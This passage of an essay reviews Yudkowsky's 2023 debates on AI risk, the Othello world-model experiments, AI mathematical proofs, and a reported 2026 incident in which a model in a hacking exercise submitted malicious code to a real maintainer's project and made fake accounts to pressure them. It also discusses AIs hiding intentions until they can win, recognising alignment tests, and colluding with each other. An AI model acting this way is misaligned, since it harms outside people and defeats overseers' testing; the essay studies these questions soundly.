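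Scott's viewers were divided. "Ross has the patience of a saint," wrote one. A programmer thought Scott had made his points very well and that many of Yudkowsky's were "strange red herrings", and wished Yudkowsky had explored the topic instead of trying to win a debate against someone who said he was no expert. One viewer gave up after an hour because the conversation was going in circles. Several others agreed at least partly with Yudkowsky on the substance. The viewer who had explained the point about pattern matching doubted that Yudkowsky had enough evidence for how powerful AI would become, or how fast.

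On LessWrong, where most readers knew the argument, the person who opened the discussion felt the conversation "didn't go so well". Another reader predicted that Yudkowsky's interviews would succeed more if he stopped interrupting hosts and getting exasperated with them, but liked how he summed up Scott's position at the end. A harsher reader blamed Scott's rambling and had hoped Scott would open by asking why Yudkowsky was so convinced that AI would kill everyone. EconTalk listeners had a similar complaint, although Roberts had asked that question and Yudkowsky had answered with another question. The questioning with Scott at least uncovered a real disagreement, but neither man had a good way to test it.

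### The Othello experiment

One of Scott's viewers suggested a test that researchers had already run. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment to address a question close to Scott's, whether networks that learn to predict sequences merely memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, or build an internal model of whatever produces the sequences.

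They used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. They didn't tell it the rules, or even which squares were next to each other. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all games, and retrained the network. The error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

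They then looked for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and tries to recover some fact from it, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates that Li and colleagues got from any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
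| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training must have added most of what the nonlinear probe found, because the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network. This check was needed because a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, and might have worked out the board from traces of the moves.

A network might still hold a board that it never uses. The researchers therefore picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and altered the network's activity until the probe read the disc as black:

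new activity = old activity − step size × slope of the probe's error on the altered board

This is gradient descent again, but it changes the network's activity during a single prediction rather than the weights. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given hadn't changed. So it was using the board to predict moves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

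Later work strengthened the finding. Linear probes had done poorly partly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work well when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. The success of such a simple probe also makes it much less likely that the probe is computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

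Some evidence also supports Scott, and Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, covers the evidence on both sides, with Othello as her main case. According to panqiwei's notes in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the models that Yuan and Søgaard tested did much worse when they had to predict two moves ahead. The notes also describe an analysis from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which suggests that the network computes its accurate board from many small rules of thumb. Scott might say that this is what he meant by imitation, a scripted soldier with a great many rules. But nobody wrote these rules, and together they give the right position in games that nobody has played before. If something is missing, it should show up as mistakes in unusual positions, and such mistakes are rare.

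### The proofs of 2026

Othello is a very limited setting, so in 2023 Scott could reasonably doubt that the result meant much for intelligence in general. Mathematics is a stronger test of whether AI only imitates, because a model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model showed that this number can grow faster than Erdős thought. It was a general reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and OpenAI found the proof while trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the result. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers,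 who wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the proof's standard.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* soon followed, presenting solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in areas from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

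People now make the imitation objection about particular proofs. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in one of them closely resembles a decade-old paper that OpenAI didn't cite but had surely used in training. In a bigger dispute, over Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been doing closely related work together, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). These complaints about credit are serious, but they don't show that the models only imitate. Mathematicians also build on old papers and other people's ideas, and the models still had to get from those to a finished proof.

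Yuen's complaint in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* may support Scott's objection better. Yuen says the proof he read spends a long time on routine preliminaries, then introduces its crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He adds that a computer-checked version gives him no understanding. The crucial idea worked, even though the write-up reads like an imperfect imitation of a mathematics paper.

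Scott can still maintain that none of this is *true* intelligence, because no performance could prove otherwise. But then the claim no longer supports his chart, which classed superintelligence as fantasy because of what he thought software could never do. An encyclopedia can't prove a theorem that isn't in it. The proofs don't amount to superintelligence, but they make it much harder to argue that a system that works by imitation can't become very capable.

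Scott's point about initiative has held up better. OpenAI's staff, rather than its models, chose the Erdős problems, and Axios reports that staff also set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars, after hearing rumours that two other major problems had been solved. But AI's lack of initiative is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because models can now do far more with a single instruction from a person.

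We also learn very little from the proofs about what such a system wants, if it wants anything. Models with quite different aims could produce the same proof, just as they could reach the same low loss in training. The Othello network kept almost perfect track of the board but did not play to win, because it had learned from games in which the players moved at random.

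## Facing informed opponents: the Coleman Hughes roundtable and the George Hotz debate

In the summer of 2023 Yudkowsky argued with three people who, unlike Ross Scott, had technical views of their own. Gary Marcus had criticised neural networks for years. Scott Aaronson had taken leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI. George Hotz, who unlocked the iPhone as a teenager, had founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems. None of them doubted that machines could become smarter than people, so these conversations moved beyond that question, where the one with Ross Scott had stalled.

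### Three positions at the roundtable

In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson guessed that Hughes wanted guests who disagreed as widely as possible while still accepting that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Aaronson sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus, and occasionally the other two argued against him.

Hughes began by saying that ChatGPT seemed pretty nice and asking what the big fear was. Yudkowsky agreed that ChatGPT was unlikely to kill everyone. As long as that remained true, he said, engineers would keep making AI more capable, and he saw no obvious point where they would have to stop. They would end up with something smarter than humanity whose preferences they couldn't shape. It might get rid of people for the reasons Yudkowsky usually gave, or it might build so many power plants that the Earth became too hot to live on. He made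 this argument in fewer than 300 words, without first asking Hughes any questions.

Marcus expected machines to overtake people eventually, whether in ten years or a thousand. But he thought Yudkowsky was anthropomorphising them, and he didn't see why they would want anything that led to human extinction. He said killing everyone would also be hard, because some people live in Antarctica and some would survive any germ. He worried about "mayhem" from systems that misunderstand what people want, and thought the danger depends on how much power people give a machine as well as how intelligent it is. Even a mediocre AI might help start a nuclear war by accident. He considered language models a dead end for alignment, since programmers can't write explicit rules into them.

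Aaronson was confident that AI would transform civilisation but uncertain about nearly everything else. When he first came across Yudkowsky's views in about 2006, he couldn't see any research that was likely to help. Researchers now had powerful AIs to experiment on, so he had grown more optimistic while Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic. At OpenAI he was working on a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would show that a text came from GPT.

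### How likely is extinction?

Marcus said he had never understood why Yudkowsky thought annihilation was certain. "It's a certainty on the present tech," Yudkowsky replied, unless his whole model was mistaken. He thought people would probably manage to avoid it if they had fifty years and unlimited retries.

Marcus then asked why the first super-genius AI would set out to annihilate humanity, when most human super-geniuses aren't very effective. Yudkowsky answered that training a system to be more capable tends to give it goals, because wanting things is an effective way of getting them. When Marcus asked why programmers couldn't hard-code a rule against annihilating the species, Yudkowsky said, "We don't know how." Marcus agreed, and thought that finding out how was one of the most important projects anyone could work on.

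This explains why a capable AI would have goals, but Marcus had also asked why those goals would be so bad for us, and Yudkowsky mostly just asserted that they would be. Marcus's point about Antarctica is also a weak reply. Isolation protects people from a plague, but not from an opponent that looks for survivors or from a planet that overheats.

Aaronson also objected that if GPT-10 were the first superintelligence with dangerous goals, people everywhere would already have GPT-9 and could use it to defend themselves. Yudkowsky asked, "Why does GPT-9 work with humans instead of with GPT-10?" Aaronson said he didn't know, but that Yudkowsky's certainty was the one part of his position he didn't accept. Yudkowsky said he wasn't asking anyone to share that certainty. He only wanted viewers to accept that someone who had studied the problem for two decades might end up with extreme probabilities.

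Aaronson's reply was weak as a defence plan but reasonable as a comment on the odds. If nobody knows whether GPT-9 would side with humans, people shouldn't count on its help or be nearly certain that it would turn against them.

### A treaty or a warning bell

Yudkowsky proposed much the same treaty as in his Time article, but he now specified that nobody should train an AI more powerful than GPT-4. He said the limit might have to fall as better algorithms made training cheaper, and that it had to cover the whole world because "any superintelligence anywhere is everyone's last problem."

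Aaronson could imagine supporting something like this in some circumstances, but he feared that threatening airstrikes to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. Marcus also thought it was much too early to bomb data centres, but he wanted countries to start drafting treaties at once, before too many people had a commercial interest in opposing them. He had been shocked when Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney running after it behaved very strangely. He had recently proposed an international agency for AI, and was astonished when Sam Altman supported the idea in front of the Senate.

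Aaronson joked that researchers just needed to delay the apocalypse by at least one year per year of research. Yudkowsky asked what that delay would look like if it wasn't a moratorium. Aaronson replied, "Well, I don't know! That's why it's research." Yudkowsky's question deserved a serious answer, since research alone doesn't slow AI companies down.

Later Aaronson asked whether Yudkowsky would have researchers stop trying to make progress. Yudkowsky said they should keep trying, but on systems at GPT-4's level, and that nobody should go past that level. The two roughly agreed about what Aaronson should do at work but disagreed about whether his employer should build the next model.

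### Can people learn from weaker systems?

Hughes argued that people could learn from early failures. Intelligence comes in degrees, he said, so the first dangerous AI might kill five people at most, and people would then step in. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic you could decide whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by giving them five dollars and seeing whether they stole it. Aaronson thought that anyone who stole a billion had probably been dishonest earlier in life. Hughes added that banks improve their defences after a ten-thousand-dollar fraud, which helps them prevent a larger one. Yudkowsky answered that a smart enough AI "knows not to play its hand early" and would cooperate until it expected to win.

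The disagreement is partly about whether AIs will misbehave clumsily before they are able to hide it, which would give people a warning. Yudkowsky said an AI might make an early, failed attempt to take over, and that the right lesson would then be to shut everything down.

Marcus wanted researchers to study bad behaviour in simulations and in "model organisms", which are small AIs built with deliberate flaws. He said they could even study human sociopaths. Yudkowsky asked what strategy an honest person with an IQ of 70 could invent to defeat a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus said this was unfair, because many people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together. The two men assumed different gaps in intelligence between people and AI, and neither could show that his assumption was right. Marcus and Aaronson both agreed that humanity is in deep trouble if it gets only one try.

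Aaronson then described something like a lie detector for language models, developed by Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. When a model had learned to give false answers, researchers could still find the true ones in one of its inner layers. Yudkowsky predicted such a detector would go off on an AI that wasn't yet clever enough to get around it. "Now what?" he asked. Aaronson said people would then have a warning bell, and would be more likely to stop if they could point to a clear experiment. Yudkowsky expected them to carry on for fear of China, and Marcus also worried that they would.

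They also discussed how OpenAI had used human ratings to make ChatGPT polite and helpful. Aaronson said this gave the model at least "a semblance of morality". Yudkowsky said he had never denied this would happen. He thought any sufficiently smart system could work out which answers people approve of, but he didn't expect it to care.

Shmi, a commenter on the transcript, thought the main question was when an alarm should make everyone stop, and regretted that the speakers turned to politics just as they reached it. Another commenter called the show superb. A third read about half of the transcript and concluded that podcasts are a poor way to work through complicated issues.

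### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise whose goal was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

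In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines what went wrong. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the situation.

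After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This fits what Yudkowsky had said about approval. The model could give the right answer when asked, but its behaviour didn't follow from that answer. But it was not the patient schemer he had described to Hughes. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased towards finishing its assigned task. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files.

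The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times for most models, and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
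| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models had low rates, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The later models' low rates may therefore reflect better behaviour in general or just better recognition of tests. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

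This supports much of what Marcus and Aaronson argued. A fairly clumsy system revealed a serious problem before it could do lasting damage. Researchers reproduced the problem, varied the conditions and measured the results, which is how Aaronson had said science makes progress. They could even read passages where the models wrote that they might be in a test. The alarm also had some effect. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. That is a better answer to "Now what?" than Yudkowsky expected, though far from the shutdown he wanted.

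Yudkowsky can claim that the trouble with testing later models supports his argument. He had told Marcus that at some point an AI "knows which answer you're looking for", and that passing a test then proves little. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, the tests will become less informative just as the models become more dangerous. Cotra makes a similar point about the companies' own benchmarks, since it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game them.

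Both sides can also cite a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They guessed that the claim was right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

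Marcus and Aaronson could point out that companies had gone far beyond GPT-4, where Yudkowsky wanted to stop, and still had time to study their mistakes. Yudkowsky could reply that if a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is little evidence that stronger successors will be safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on good experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

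Weaker systems did misbehave in ways people could learn from. Nobody yet knows whether those lessons will hold for a superintelligence, which was the harder part of Yudkowsky's objection.

### Hotz on the speed of takeoff

Hotz chose most of the topics in the August debate and raised objections, while Yudkowsky defended his own position. Hotz granted more than many critics do, accepting that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence could go with almost any goal. But he didn't believe that an AI could suddenly become vastly smarter on a server farm and kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

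Yudkowsky said his argument didn't depend on things happening that fast, because humans would lose if the gap between them and AI became large enough, however long that took. Hotz kept returning to the timing. He said politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one year away or a thousand before they acted, and that a slow rise would give people time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at this, because he had seen the people working on alignment and didn't think they would solve it.

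Several times Hotz said they now agreed there would be no fast takeoff. Each time Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't agreed, and that his conclusion didn't depend on a fast takeoff. Zvi thought Hotz was trying to refute one step in a long argument that Yudkowsky could make without it. But the speed of takeoff matters more than Yudkowsky allowed. He had told Marcus that he would be much more hopeful with fifty years and unlimited retries, and a slow takeoff might at least provide the time.

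Hotz predicted that there would be no superintelligence within ten years. He cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars within ten years, but by the time of the debate driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. His prediction about superintelligence still has years to run. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which Yudkowsky expects to drive a fast takeoff. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

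Hotz also argued that companies and governments are superintelligences we already live with. Yudkowsky disagreed, because outsiders can often spot their mistakes. They discussed a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves online. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of people could beat Stockfish 15, however much they practised.

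### Would the AIs cooperate?

Yudkowsky compared people to planets, AIs that could help us to moons, and other AIs to suns, which outweigh any number of moons and planets. Hotz asked why the suns should work together against us, when humans mostly fight other humans. He said he would fight back with his own AIs, and that an AI that wanted atoms could more easily take Jupiter. Yudkowsky thought an AI would act against people first, because they could build rival AIs. He expected sufficiently smart AIs to make deals with each other unless one could exterminate the other.

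This led them to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two superintelligences can each keep a truce or attack. In this example the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first AI and then for the second:

| | Second AI keeps the truce | Second AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI keeps the truce** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First AI attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second AI keeps the truce, the first gets 5 by attacking and only 3 by keeping it. If the second AI attacks, the first gets 1 by attacking back and 0 by keeping the truce. Attacking is therefore better for each AI whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping the truce.

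People often escape this because they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each side will punish one betrayal by attacking for ever. Then:

value of keeping the truce = 3 ÷ (1 − *p*)

value of betraying it = 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The truce is at least as good when *p* is at least one half. But an AI that could destroy its rival in one attack wouldn't have to worry about the next round, so superintelligences might need some other way to trust each other.

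Hotz said there was no solution. He thought AIs could never prove to each other that they would cooperate, especially if they were giant inscrutable matrices, so they would betray each other forever. Yudkowsky replied that they would have a strong motive to find a solution and would be smart enough to do it. He also doubted that superintelligences would still be built like the language models of 2023.

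Yudkowsky's position had some mathematical support from work he and several colleagues had done about a decade earlier on programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One of these programs cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate rather than get stuck waiting for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate, so such a proof exists, and each program can find it. There is no such proof when the other program always attacks, so the cautious program also attacks.

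So cooperation is possible in principle, but Hotz's case was stronger in practice. Nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave. Even if AIs could read each other's code, each would have to know that the other was running the code it had shown. One reader of Zvi's notes thought this was the crux and suspected it had no practical solution. Another suggested that AIs could appoint simple, readable programs to negotiate for them, but admitted that each side would still need a reason to expect the other to honour the deal.

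Hotz also needed to explain why humans would be saved if AIs failed to cooperate. He ended by describing a future in which AIs fought each other over resources while humans went on fighting humans, and he was content with it. Patel asked Hotz why an AI wouldn't kill him once it had surrounded the sun with solar collectors. Hotz said this would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Zvi couldn't understand why anyone would find the future Hotz described reassuring, since he thought a war among AIs would eventually leave no humans. But he also thought Yudkowsky could have left out the claim that AIs would unite against humans. Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on it, and Hotz plainly found it hard to believe.

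Zvi thought the debate went well for about half its length, then got worse as Hotz reached questions he hadn't prepared for. Hotz usually changed the subject after Yudkowsky replied, even when the reply wasn't fully convincing and he could have pressed further. A reader who sided with Hotz on the bigger picture also wanted him to pursue his individual points in more depth.
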